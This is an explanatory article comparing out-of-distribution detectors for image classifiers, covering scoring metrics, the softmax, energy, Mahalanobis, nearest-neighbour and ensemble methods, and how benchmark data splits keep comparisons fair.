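# Comparing classifier-based, feature-based and uncertainty-based out-of-distribution detectors on identical train and test splits

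## What is an out-of-distribution detector, and how is it scored?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector flags inputs that differ from the data a machine-learning model was trained on. Detectors are needed because most classifiers cannot decline to classify an input. A classifier trained on ten kinds of object will assign an eleventh kind to one of the ten, often with high confidence. Most detectors belong to one of three families. A classifier-based detector uses the model's output, a feature-based detector compares the model's internal activations with those produced by the training data, and an uncertainty-based detector measures how much several predictions disagree. Whether one family outperforms another depends on the data, the trained network and how each detector was tuned. It also depends on what the score means, which is not fully settled.

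CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, including bird, cat and ship. A classifier trained on it assigns one of those ten classes to any image, even a handwritten 7 or an otter. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the enlarged second release of a public benchmark, says that an ideal classifier should decide whether an image belongs to any known class and, if it does, name the class. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the first of these two tasks.

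### Inside and outside the distribution

In-distribution (ID) data come from the distribution that supplied the training data, which for a classifier mainly means from its classes. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from outside it. Zhang and colleagues found no general definition in earlier work and proposed one. Their definition compares a second distribution with a reference distribution, both over pairs (x, y) of an input and its label. The second distribution is OOD if, for every δ between 0 and 1, some region of the space of pairs holds more than δ of its probability and less than any positive ε of the reference's. This means that nearly all of the second distribution lies where the reference has almost no probability. A picture of a car, labelled "car", is OOD for a data set of animals because no such pair occurs there.

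Read literally, that definition would also seem to cover drawings of dogs if the model had seen only dog photographs. Researchers call a change of class a semantic shift, and a change in style, lighting or image quality that leaves the classes alone a covariate shift. They disagree about what counts as OOD. Zhang and colleagues go by class, so they count a blurry image of a dog as ID, and they add a harder "full-spectrum" test in which a detector has to accept such images as ID. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in the university lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, defines ID more narrowly, so that dog breeds missing from the training set are OOD too.

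There is a practical reason to count covariate-shifted images as out-of-distribution. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for medical images, treats tissue slides from a different scanner and surgical video obscured by smoke as covariate-shifted, since the labels still apply. But medical training data are often scarce, and a model that copes with every scanner may be out of reach, so a warning about an unfamiliar scanner can be more useful than another attempt to make the model robust. Most image benchmarks nonetheless define out-of-distribution by class, and under that convention a detector that flags a ship in fog has raised a false alarm.

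Some OOD inputs are far easier to spot than others. Near-OOD test sets closely resemble the ID data, and far-OOD test sets plainly differ from it. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues put CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet in the near group because both contain photographs of objects and animals. Their far group contains handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses this division. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 share no classes, but *OODformer* (2021) points out that CIFAR-10 has trucks and CIFAR-100 has pickup trucks.

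Papers differ in which datasets they label near-OOD or far-OOD, and in how they decide. The first version of the *OpenOOD* benchmark (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) labels Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes) near-OOD for a model of handwritten digits, while Valdenegro-Toro lists it as far. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) measured distances with CLIP, a large pretrained image-and-text model, and placed the house numbers in a middle group for CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, with its thousand varied classes, Zhang and colleagues grouped the test sets by how well existing detectors did on them rather than by content, so near-OOD there means the sets on which those detectors did worse.

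### From picture to score

A neural classifier passes an image through a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The lists in the middle are the network's features, and detectors most often use the last one before the output. The final layer combines those features into one number per class, called a logit, and the class with the largest logit is the prediction. The softmax function then converts the logits into numbers that look like probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. Logits of 5, 2 and 1 become roughly 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%.

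The softmax values always add up to 100% across the known classes, with nothing set aside for "none of these". Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its average confidence in the digit it picked was 91%.

A detector gives each input a score S(x) and compares it with a threshold λ. It classifies the input as OOD if S(x) is at least λ, and as ID otherwise. One simple score is 1 minus the largest softmax probability, so that low confidence gives a high score. Valdenegro-Toro notes that some methods instead give low scores to OOD inputs. Anyone comparing detectors has to negate those scores first, or an excellent detector will appear to perform very badly.

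### AUROC, FPR95 and average precision on eight pictures

Suppose a detector built on a CIFAR-10 classifier scores four ID and four OOD images. The table lists these invented scores from highest to lowest.

| Picture | Truth | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 7 | OOD | 0.9 |
| House number | OOD | 0.8 |
| Frog, badly lit | ID | 0.7 |
| Camel | OOD | 0.6 |
| Otter | OOD | 0.4 |
| Cat | ID | 0.3 |
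| Ship | ID | 0.2 |
| Horse | ID | 0.1 |

The main metric is usually AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a more OOD-like score than a random ID input, so we can compute it by counting pairs. Four OOD pictures and four ID pictures make sixteen pairs. The 7 and the house number each get a more OOD-like score than all four ID pictures, which gives eight correctly ordered pairs. The camel and the otter each get a more OOD-like score than the cat, the ship and the horse but a less OOD-like score than the frog, which gives six more. Fourteen correctly ordered pairs out of sixteen is an AUROC of 87.5%. Random guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gets 100%.

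The area under the ROC curve has the same value. The curve plots the share of OOD pictures flagged against the share of ID pictures flagged as the threshold moves from the top of the table to the bottom. It rises to 50% before the first false alarm, stays level when the frog is flagged, then rises to 100%. The area is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.875.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which is both convenient and a limitation. In the noise experiment, the digit classifier was 91% confident on noise, but Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 90%, because most real digits received even higher confidence. However, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) argue in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* that two detectors can both reach 100% even if one leaves a wide gap between ID and OOD scores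 and the other a very narrow one. A small error in placing the threshold would make the second detector misclassify many inputs but barely affect the first.

A detector in use has one threshold, and FPR95 measures its errors at a single threshold. It is the false positive rate (the share of negatives wrongly labelled positive) at the threshold where the true positive rate (the share of positives correctly labelled) is 95%. Its value depends on whether in-distribution or out-of-distribution inputs are called positive.

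With OOD as the positive class, the detector must flag at least 95% of the OOD pictures. There are only four, so it must flag all of them, and the threshold has to drop to the otter's score of 0.4. At that threshold it also flags the frog, one of four ID pictures, so FPR95 is 25%.

If ID is the positive class instead, the detector must accept all four ID pictures, so the threshold has to rise above the frog's 0.7. It then also accepts the camel and the otter, two of the four OOD pictures, so FPR95 is 50%. The same eight scores gave 25% with OOD as the positive class, because FPR95 was then the share of ID pictures wrongly flagged when nearly all OOD pictures had to be caught. AUROC is 87.5% under either convention, since swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the scores leaves every pairwise comparison unchanged.

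Papers differ on whether OOD or ID is the positive class. Zhang and colleagues call OOD positive, citing machine-learning convention and Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a reinforcement-learning benchmark, does the same, measuring false alarms among clean inputs at the threshold that catches 95% of anomalies. But the first version of OpenOOD called ID positive, so that benchmark changed convention between releases, and *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (2023) describes ID as the usual choice in work on text. Gutbrod and colleagues state that OOD is positive but define FPR95 at the point where 95% of the ID data are correctly classified, which treats ID as positive. Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, complain that papers cite one another's figures while switching conventions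 without saying so. They recommend putting the positive class in the metric's name, as FPR95-ID or FPR95-OOD.

The choice of positive class also determines how the threshold is set. If ID is positive, the threshold depends only on the ID scores and is the same for every OOD test set, whereas if OOD is positive, it changes with each test set. A deployed system could not adjust its threshold this way. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues set a single threshold for ODIN, a well-known detector, so that it rejected 5% of CIFAR-10 images. It then missed 4.3% of the images from Tiny ImageNet and 50.9% of the house numbers, even though its AUROC on the house numbers was 89.9%. *ICONIC-444* (2026), a test on a data set of 3.1 million images, also warns that an AUROC above 90% does not guarantee a low false positive rate at the threshold one would use.

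Average precision, which papers usually report as AUPR (area under the precision–recall curve), has a different weakness because it depends on the ratio of ID to OOD inputs in the test set. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are positive. With OOD as positive, the precisions at the four OOD pictures, going down the table, are 1 of 1, 2 of 2, 3 of 4 and 4 of 5, which average about 89%. If the test set had held ten horses, ten ships, ten cats and ten badly lit frogs, with the same scores as before, all ten frogs would come ahead of the camel. The last two precisions would fall to 3 of 13 and 4 of 14, and average precision would drop to about 63%. AUROC and both FPR95 values would stay the same. With ID as positive, the same change would raise average precision from about 92% to about 99%.

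Published results show how much the area under the precision–recall curve depends on the mix of test inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported an AUROC of 95% both for CIFAR-10 against photographs of scenes and for film reviews against product reviews. With OOD as positive, the areas under the precision–recall curve were 97% and 60%. Random guessing would have scored 67% and 11%, because OOD inputs made up most of the picture test and a small part of the review test. Average precision is still useful because, unlike the other metrics, it reflects how many alarms are real. But it does so only for the mix in the test set, so a figure reported without that mix and the positive class is nearly impossible to interpret.

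### Why published results did not line up

Definitions were one of several problems. By 2023 there were hundreds of papers on OOD detection, and Zhang and colleagues identified three pitfalls that made it hard to tell whether the field was making progress.

One problem is confusing terminology. Open-set recognition has essentially the same goal as OOD detection, which is to spot inputs whose class the model never learned. Researchers in each branch compared their methods among themselves, on their own benchmarks. An open-set paper would typically split one data set, for example treating six classes of CIFAR-10 as known and the other four as unknown, while an OOD paper would keep CIFAR-10 whole and use other data sets as the unknowns. A good result in one branch therefore gave little idea of how the method would do in the other.

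Inconsistent data sets also caused problems within each branch. Zhang and colleagues surveyed the test settings of more than a hundred recent papers from leading conferences and found no consistent pairing of OOD sets with ID sets. Resized versions of two popular sets contained visible artefacts, so a detector could succeed by detecting the resizing. Yang and colleagues had already objected that some methods appeared only on data sets where they did well, and that image preprocessing differed even between papers that shared a benchmark.

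The networks underneath the detectors, called backbones, also differed. For CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a wide residual network, ODIN's published weights are for a DenseNet, and Zhang and colleagues used a smaller residual network, ResNet-18. These differences matter because some detectors lose much of their advantage on another architecture, as Zhang and colleagues found.

The remaining pitfall, erroneous practice, is the most damaging to any single result. Many detectors have adjustable settings, and some researchers chose these settings, or even trained the model, using the same OOD data they later used for the test. The reported figure then measures performance on data already used to develop the detector. The benchmark's first version had a related fault, acknowledged in its successor. Some classes in the OOD data provided for training also appeared in the OOD test sets, so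 a model could learn to recognise them.

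## How do the three families of detector work, and what does each one need?

Suppose a classifier that knows three classes, cat, horse and ship, receives a picture of an otter. Real networks have hundreds or thousands of features, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. For the otter, they are a = 8 and b = 4. The last layer computes the logits as 1.5a + b − 11 for cat, 4b − 14 for horse and 3.5a + b − 31 for ship. This gives 5, 2 and 1, the same logits as in the earlier softmax example, so the classifier is 93.6% confident that the otter is a cat.

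Detectors can give different results for this picture because each family uses a different part of the calculation. All the formulas below give higher scores to more OOD-like inputs, with the original paper's sign reversed where necessary.

### Classifier-based scores

The simplest detector uses the score already introduced, 1 minus the largest softmax probability. If fᵢ is the logit of class i, and Σⱼ means a sum over all the classes, then

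pᵢ(x) = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

S(x) = 1 − maxᵢ pᵢ(x)

This is Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline, usually abbreviated MSP, for maximum softmax probability. With a threshold of 0.2, the detector would accept about 95% of the cats, horses and ships in this invented example. It would also accept the otter, which scores 0.064.

MSP is crude, but *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described it as a general-purpose baseline that is not trivial to beat. Low confidence can simply mean that a familiar picture is hard to classify. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the same score to separate CIFAR-10 pictures that their network got right from those it got wrong, and reached an AUROC of 93%. So a badly lit frog, which belongs to a CIFAR-10 class, may get the same score as an otter, which does not. Softmax also discards the overall size of the logits,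 so logits of 105, 102 and 101 would give exactly the same probabilities as 5, 2 and 1.

The maximum logit score keeps that size:

S(x) = −maxᵢ fᵢ(x)

*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed the maximum logit for problems with many similar classes. A classifier with a thousand classes often splits its probability among several look-alikes, so an ordinary picture can get a low top probability. Logits do not have to add up to a fixed total, so several can be high at once. With ResNet-50 networks, using the maximum logit instead of the top probability raised the average AUROC from 85.2% to 87.2% with ImageNet as the ID data, and from 76.0% to 85.8% with Places365, a collection of scene photographs. On CIFAR-10, which has ten distinct classes, the average rose only from 90.08% to 90.22%, which may be why earlier work on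 small data sets had overlooked the score. On one kind of random noise, the ImageNet network's AUROC fell from 89% to 79%.

The energy score uses all the logits:

S(x) = −T · ln Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x) / T)

T is a setting called the temperature, and with T = 1 the score needs no tuning. The otter's energy is −ln 158.5, or −5.07. Its maximum logit score is −5, and the two are close whenever one logit is much larger than the rest. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) shows that at T = 1, the logarithm of the largest softmax probability equals the energy plus the largest logit (for the otter, −5.07 + 5 = −0.07). ID inputs tend to have lower energy and a higher top logit, so adding the two cancels part of the signal. In the paper's example, a CIFAR-10 picture and a house number had nearly identical top probabilities, 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

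On a CIFAR-10 network and six OOD sets, using energy instead of softmax cut the average FPR95 (with ID as positive) from 51.0% to 33.0%. Average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and AUROC fell on the texture and house-number sets. Liu and colleagues also argue that energy tracks how probable an input is under the training distribution, because training pushes down the energy of ID data. But the training loss does not fix the overall level of an image's logits. Adding 3 to every logit lowers the energy by 3 and leaves the probabilities, and therefore the loss, unchanged. The theory therefore does not settle whether energy separates ID from OOD inputs better than softmax does, and this has to be tested on each network.

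ODIN, from Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, keeps the softmax score but changes what goes into it. It first divides every logit by a temperature T before applying softmax, giving probabilities pᵢ(x; T). It then works out how each pixel affects the largest of these, nudges every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises it, and runs the network again on the altered picture x̃:

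x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ln maxᵢ pᵢ(x; T))

S(x) = 1 − maxᵢ pᵢ(x̃; T)

The symbol ∇ₓ stands for the gradient, the rate of change with respect to each pixel. Liang and colleagues found that the nudge tends to raise the top probability more for ID pictures than for OOD ones, which widens the gap between their scores.

The temperature can be very high. At T = 1000 the otter's three probabilities become 33.41%, 33.31% and 33.28%. These are still useful because a detector only has to rank pictures by their top probability. At such temperatures the top probability depends almost entirely on the gap between the largest logit and the average logit (2.33 here), so it no longer saturates near 100%. With T = 1000, ε = 0.0012 and a threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 pictures, a CIFAR-10 network accepted 4.3% of Tiny ImageNet crops as familiar, down from 34.7%. The search for such values covered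 ten temperatures and 21 sizes of nudge (210 combinations) and used 1,000 images held out from each OOD data set.

### Feature-based scores

To use Mahalanobis distance, one runs the training set through the network once and averages the feature vectors h of each class i to get a class mean μᵢ. One also computes a covariance matrix C, which records how much each feature varies within a class and how the features vary together. All the classes share this matrix. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class mean, measured in units of that variation:

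dᵢ(x) = (h − μᵢ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μᵢ)

S(x) = minᵢ dᵢ(x)

In the example, the class means are (6, 1) for cats, (0, 4) for horses and (14, 1) for ships. Within each class, the first feature has a standard deviation of 2, the second has a standard deviation of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. The otter's squared distance from the cat mean is then (8 − 6)²/4 + (4 − 1)²/1 = 10. The squared distances from the horse and ship means are 16 and 18. If each class follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in two dimensions), about 95% of its pictures have a squared distance below 6. Fewer than 1% have a squared distance of 10 or more, so Mahalanobis distance flags the otter, which softmax accepted.

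Both scores are computed from the same two distances. The otter's logits are 10 minus half of each distance, because the last layer in this example is the one that Gaussian classes of equal size would produce. Softmax depends only on the differences between the logits, so it reflects that the otter is much nearer to the cats than to any other class, but not that it is also far from the cats.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, justified Mahalanobis-based detection by noting that Gaussian classes with a shared covariance lead to class probabilities of exactly the softmax form. The features of a softmax classifier might therefore be Gaussian too. To test this, they assigned each test picture to the class with the nearest mean and found that this was about as accurate as the network's own predictions.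 That supports the idea but doesn't prove it, since the classes could be well separated without being Gaussian. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that the method's results vary widely between networks. They trace this to large differences in the length of the feature vectors, a sign that the Gaussian assumption fails badly. They propose dividing each feature vector by its length first, which consistently improved Mahalanobis-based detection in tests on 44 models.

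The full method of Lee and colleagues has two optional additions. The first slightly changes the input pixels, as ODIN does, to reduce the distance to the nearest class. The second computes a distance at several layers of the network and takes a weighted sum, with weights from a small classifier fitted to validation examples. Papers often call the method "Mahalanobis" whether or not it includes these additions.

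*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) starts from the observation that the plain method often fails on inputs that resemble the training data. The fix, relative Mahalanobis distance, fits one more Gaussian to all the training features with the class labels ignored, and subtracts the distance d₀ from that background distribution:

S(x) = minᵢ dᵢ(x) − d₀(x)

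Features that vary a lot but have little to do with class add to both distances, so much of their effect cancels in the subtraction. For the otter, with equal numbers of cats, horses and ships, d₀ is 2.85 and the relative score is 7.15. That still counts as OOD here, because the subtraction can only lower a score, so about 95% or more of the familiar pictures must still score below 6.

The k-nearest-neighbours detector does without Gaussians. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) scales every feature vector to length 1, giving z = h / ‖h‖, and measures the ordinary straight-line distance from the new picture to its k-th closest training picture:

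S(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

The otter's scaled features are (0.89, 0.45). An ordinary training cat with features (4, 2), at a Mahalanobis distance of only 2 from the class mean, has the same scaled features, so the distance between the two pictures is zero. Since plenty of cats have similar features, the k-th neighbour is likely to be very close as well, and this detector would accept the otter. Scaling removed the difference in length that had distinguished the otter from the cats, but on another picture it might remove only noise. Two feature-based detectors can therefore give different results for the same features.

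Feature-based detectors also differ in how much data they store. Take a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features in its last hidden layer, trained on ImageNet's roughly 1.2 million images. Mahalanobis distance stores 1,000 class means and one covariance matrix, about 25 megabytes. Nearest neighbours stores the feature vector of every training image, about 10 gigabytes, unless only a sample is kept.

Both are estimates from a finite set of pictures, as Lee and Kang (2026) point out in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*. They repeatedly redrew the reference set and measured how much each input's score changed, using a simplified score, the distance to the nearest class mean plus a penalty based on the overall mean. The main source of instability was the spread of the nearest class in the direction of the input, divided by the square root of the number of reference pictures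 in that class. In a skin lesion data set, the classes ranged from 80 to 4,693 pictures, so with equal spread, a score that depends on the rarest class would be almost eight times as unstable as one that depends on the most common class.

### Uncertainty-based scores

Uncertainty-based detectors need several predictions for the same picture. A deep ensemble gets them from several networks trained separately on the same data from different random starting weights. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) presented this as a simple alternative to Bayesian methods, which estimate a probability distribution over a network's weights.

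Monte Carlo dropout gets several predictions from a single network. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step, normally only during training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) showed in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* that training with dropout can be read as approximate Bayesian inference. If dropout stays on at test time, each pass uses a different random selection of units and gives a slightly different prediction.

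Both methods end with M sets of class probabilities, p₁ to p_M, whose average is p̄. The usual measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, called entropy, is H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ. It is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has the same. The entropy of the average prediction splits into two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + I

The left-hand side is the predictive entropy. The first term on the right is the expected entropy, which is the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions. The second, I, is the mutual information between the prediction and the choice of network, which is zero only when all the networks give the same probabilities. Researchers often call the expected entropy aleatoric uncertainty, meaning uncertainty from ambiguity in the data, and the mutual information epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about which network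 is right.

Let the otter classifier be one of three networks. The table gives each one's probabilities and entropy.

| | Cat | Horse | Ship | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.936 | 0.047 | 0.017 | 0.27 |
| Network 2 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Network 3 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| Average prediction | 0.562 | 0.382 | 0.056 | 0.85 |

The three individual entropies average 0.60, so the mutual information is 0.85 − 0.60, or about 0.26 using the unrounded values. If familiar pictures rarely exceed 0.1, the ensemble flags the otter.

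Suppose all three networks give a blurry photograph a 50% probability of being a cat and a 50% probability of being a horse. Its predictive entropy is 0.69, not far below the otter's, but its mutual information is zero. A detector that uses mutual information accepts the photograph, while one that uses predictive entropy may reject both it and the otter. A description of a deep ensemble detector is therefore incomplete unless it names the score. Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier (2022), in *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe Monte Carlo dropout as averaging the softmax scores over several passes, which differs from both scores.

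Networks with the same training data and architecture can make the same mistake, and an ensemble can't detect a mistake through disagreement if all its networks share it. If all three networks had made the same prediction for the otter, with a 93.6% probability of cat, the mutual information would have been zero and the ensemble would have confidently accepted it.

Some methods try to estimate uncertainty from a single pass through one network. One is feature-space density, which Lee and Kang list among the standard estimators of a model's uncertainty, alongside ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. It estimates how common an image's features are among the training features and treats rare ones as a sign of uncertainty. In practice this is close to Mahalanobis distance, which Lee and colleagues describe as a measure of log probability density.

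### Hybrids

A hybrid detector uses both the features and the output layer. ViM finds the directions in which the training features vary most, measures how much of the new picture's feature vector lies outside them, and uses that amount as the logit of an extra "none of these" class. ReAct caps unusually large feature values before the last layer computes the logits, which stops a few extreme activations from producing a confident answer. ASH removes most of the activations in a late layer and simplifies the rest. ReAct and ASH change the features but need a separate formula to score them, usually energy, so a ReAct result usually reflects the cap and the energy score together.

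### Two meanings of "uncertainty-based"

The names of the families are not standard, and "uncertainty-based" is the most confusing. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses it for maximum softmax probability, maximum logit, energy and the entropy of one network's prediction, and also calls these scores logit-based. Calling them uncertainty-based makes sense because they measure how unsure a classifier is about which known class to choose, though the paper's main criticism is that this is the wrong thing to measure. The paper discusses ensembles separately, as an attempted improvement.

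Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, call the same scores classification-based because they come from the classifier's output. They sort 21 detectors into five groups: seven classification-based, four feature-based, seven hybrid, two that use several layers of the network, and one that uses gradients. None of the 21 measures disagreement between networks.

The claim "feature-based detectors beat uncertainty-based ones" could be about softmax in one paper and ensembles in another, and a reader who missed this could reject ensembles based on results that didn't include them. Abbreviations can also mislead. MCD stands for Monte Carlo dropout in the paper by Kirchheim and colleagues, but in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues it is a training method that gives one network several output heads and encourages them to disagree about OOD examples.

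As defined at the start, the three families are distinguished by what a score is computed from, not by what it is meant to represent. The entropy of a single network's prediction is therefore classifier-based, and feature-space density is feature-based despite its other name. An ensemble that only averages its members' probabilities and takes the largest is a borderline case, and its clearest label is "ensemble with maximum softmax probability".

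### What each detector needs

The table lists what each method needs in its usual form. "Passes" is the number of forward passes per test image, and M is the number of ensemble members or dropout samples.

| Detector | Kept from the training data | Trained networks | Passes | Changes to training | Settings to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax, maximum logit, energy | Nothing | 1 | 1 forward | None | None (energy at T = 1) |
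| ODIN | Nothing | 1 | 2 forward, 1 backward | None | Temperature, size of nudge |
| Mahalanobis, plain | Class means, shared covariance | 1 | 1 forward | None | None |
| Mahalanobis with both extras | The same for every layer used | 1 | At least 2 forward, 1 backward | None | Size of nudge, layer weights |
| Relative Mahalanobis | As plain, plus overall mean and covariance | 1 | 1 forward | None | None |
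| Nearest neighbours | All feature vectors, or a sample | 1 | 1 forward, plus a search | None | k, size of sample |
| Deep ensemble | Nothing | M | M forward | M separate training runs | M, which score |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Nothing | 1 | Up to M forward | Dropout during training | Dropout rate, M, which score |
| ViM | Main directions of variation, a scaling factor | 1 | 1 forward | None | Number of directions |
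| ReAct | Typical activation sizes | 1 | 1 forward | None | Level of the cap |
| ASH | Nothing | 1 | 1 forward | None | Share of activations to remove |

Any of these detectors can also run on a network trained with outlier exposure, in which the classifier learns to make low-confidence predictions on auxiliary OOD examples. This adds an entry to the fifth column and a data set that the other methods don't use.

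Some entries depend on how the network is built. Kirchheim and colleagues used a ResNet-18 with dropout only on its last features, so only the final layer changes from pass to pass and the extra samples take almost no extra compute. Liang and colleagues trained their networks with a dropout rate of zero. Monte Carlo dropout on those networks would give M identical predictions, so adding it to their comparison would require training new networks, and the two detectors would no longer be running on the same model.

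A comparison can use identical images throughout and still be unfair, because an ensemble of five gets five times the training. Part of its advantage may come from the extra networks rather than from measuring disagreement. In the otter example, averaging the three networks' probabilities raises the maximum softmax score from 0.06 to 0.44, above the threshold of 0.2, without measuring disagreement. A fairer test would also compute the softmax score from all three networks.

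Feature-based detectors have a different kind of advantage, which is that they use the training data again after training has finished. Their results therefore depend on how many training images each class has. A softmax score uses the training data only through the network's weights. If two papers use the same network and test images but one fits its class means to a tenth of the training set, their softmax results are directly comparable but their Mahalanobis results are not.

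The settings column matters as much as the others. Plain maximum softmax has nothing to adjust, whereas ODIN's original search tried 210 combinations of settings and used OOD examples to choose among them. Those examples give the detector information about unfamiliar inputs that a method with no settings cannot use.

In an experiment by Lee and colleagues, Mahalanobis distance beat ODIN only once it had settings of its own to tune. They trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10, ran every detector on that network and the same test images, and measured how many house numbers each one caught when its threshold accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 pictures. Maximum softmax caught 32.5%, ODIN 86.6% and plain Mahalanobis distance 54.5%. Mahalanobis distance caught 92.3% with the nudge to the pixels, and 96.4% with the weighted layers as well.

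## Which data must be shared, and which must be kept apart?

A fair comparison of detectors has to fix six sets of data: in-distribution and out-of-distribution pictures for training, for validation (mainly choosing settings) and for testing. In the house-number experiment by Lee and colleagues, every detector used the same network and test pictures, but that isn't enough because detectors also use data before the test. Zhang and colleagues list Lee and colleagues' paper among several that chose their settings with test samples, so the test pictures had already influenced some of the scores.

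Kirchheim and colleagues define the six sets by splitting a data set in two ways. They split the classes into known classes and three groups of unknown classes, one each for OOD training, OOD validation and OOD testing. They also split the individual pictures into training, validation and test pictures. Some of the six sets can be empty. A plain softmax detector, for example, needs no OOD training or validation set.

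| Set | Purpose | Who must share it | What it must not overlap with |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID training | Trains the classifier, supplies class means and neighbours | Every method | Pictures in the other ID sets, all OOD classes |
| ID validation | Helps to choose settings and when to stop training | Every method | Pictures in the ID training and test sets, all OOD classes |
| ID test | The familiar part of the test | Every method | Pictures in the other ID sets, all OOD classes |
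| OOD training | Auxiliary examples for outlier exposure | Every method that trains on outliers | Known classes, classes in the other OOD sets |
| OOD validation | Helps to choose settings | Every method with settings | Known classes, classes in the other OOD sets |
| OOD test | The unfamiliar part of the test | Every method | Known classes, classes in the other OOD sets |

The three ID sets contain the same classes but different pictures, because a classifier that has learned cats should recognise a cat it has never seen. The three OOD sets must contain different classes from one another, because a detector has to handle classes it wasn't trained on. If otters appear in both the OOD training set and the OOD test set, the network can learn what an otter looks like. The first version of OpenOOD had this overlap, and Zhang and colleagues write that it silently turned detection into a trivial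 supervised classification problem.

Only some methods use the OOD training set, so a single ranking of all methods would partly measure which ones had more data. Zhang and colleagues put the methods that train on outliers in a separate group and mark the best result within each group.

### The splits in OpenOOD v1.5

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Zhang and colleagues train on all 50,000, set aside 1,000 of the test images for ID validation and test on the other 9,000. Taking validation images from the test set makes sense because a network is usually more confident on images it was trained on than on new ones. For ImageNet, they split the 50,000 official validation images into 45,000 for testing and 5,000 for validation. They keep the 1.2 million training images unchanged, so anyone can evaluate an existing ImageNet model without retraining it.

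The OOD sets come from other collections. Zhang and colleagues removed images that overlapped with the CIFAR classes, 1,203 from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from the scene photographs of Places365. They then held out another 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images, covering 20 classes, as the OOD validation set. None of those classes appears in an OOD test set.

TIN-597 is a training set for methods that train on outliers. It consists of the 800 ImageNet classes that Tiny ImageNet does not use, minus 203 classes related to CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, which were identified with WordNet, a database that links words by meaning. The full ImageNet benchmark has no OOD training set, because images that do not overlap with the OOD test sets are hard to find.

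These rules keep classes separate but still allow validation and test images to come from the same source. The OOD validation images come from Tiny ImageNet, as does one of the two near-OOD test sets for CIFAR-10. Settings that suit the visual style of Tiny ImageNet could therefore help more on that test set than on inputs from an unfamiliar source.

The same goes for TIN-597, and the results show an effect. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, outlier exposure reached an average near-OOD AUROC of 88.3%, against 80.3% for maximum softmax probability on a normally trained network. On the far-OOD sets it reached 81.4%, about the same as the 82.4% for the nearest-neighbours detector, which used no outliers. Zhang and colleagues attribute the near-OOD gain to the resemblance between TIN-597 and Tiny ImageNet.

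Li and colleagues show that training with outliers can teach a network to recognise only a narrow range of OOD inputs. They trained a ResNet-18 on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboard and porcupine, plus an explicit "OOD" class made of cups and skyscrapers. The network then recognised bottles and cans as OOD but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups. No test class had appeared in training, so the split was clean by the class rule, but the result still depended mostly on the choice of outliers. When they used TIN-597 as the outlier set for a CIFAR-10 network, detection improved on most OOD sets but not on handwritten digits. The network also became more than 10% less accurate on altered images of familiar classes.

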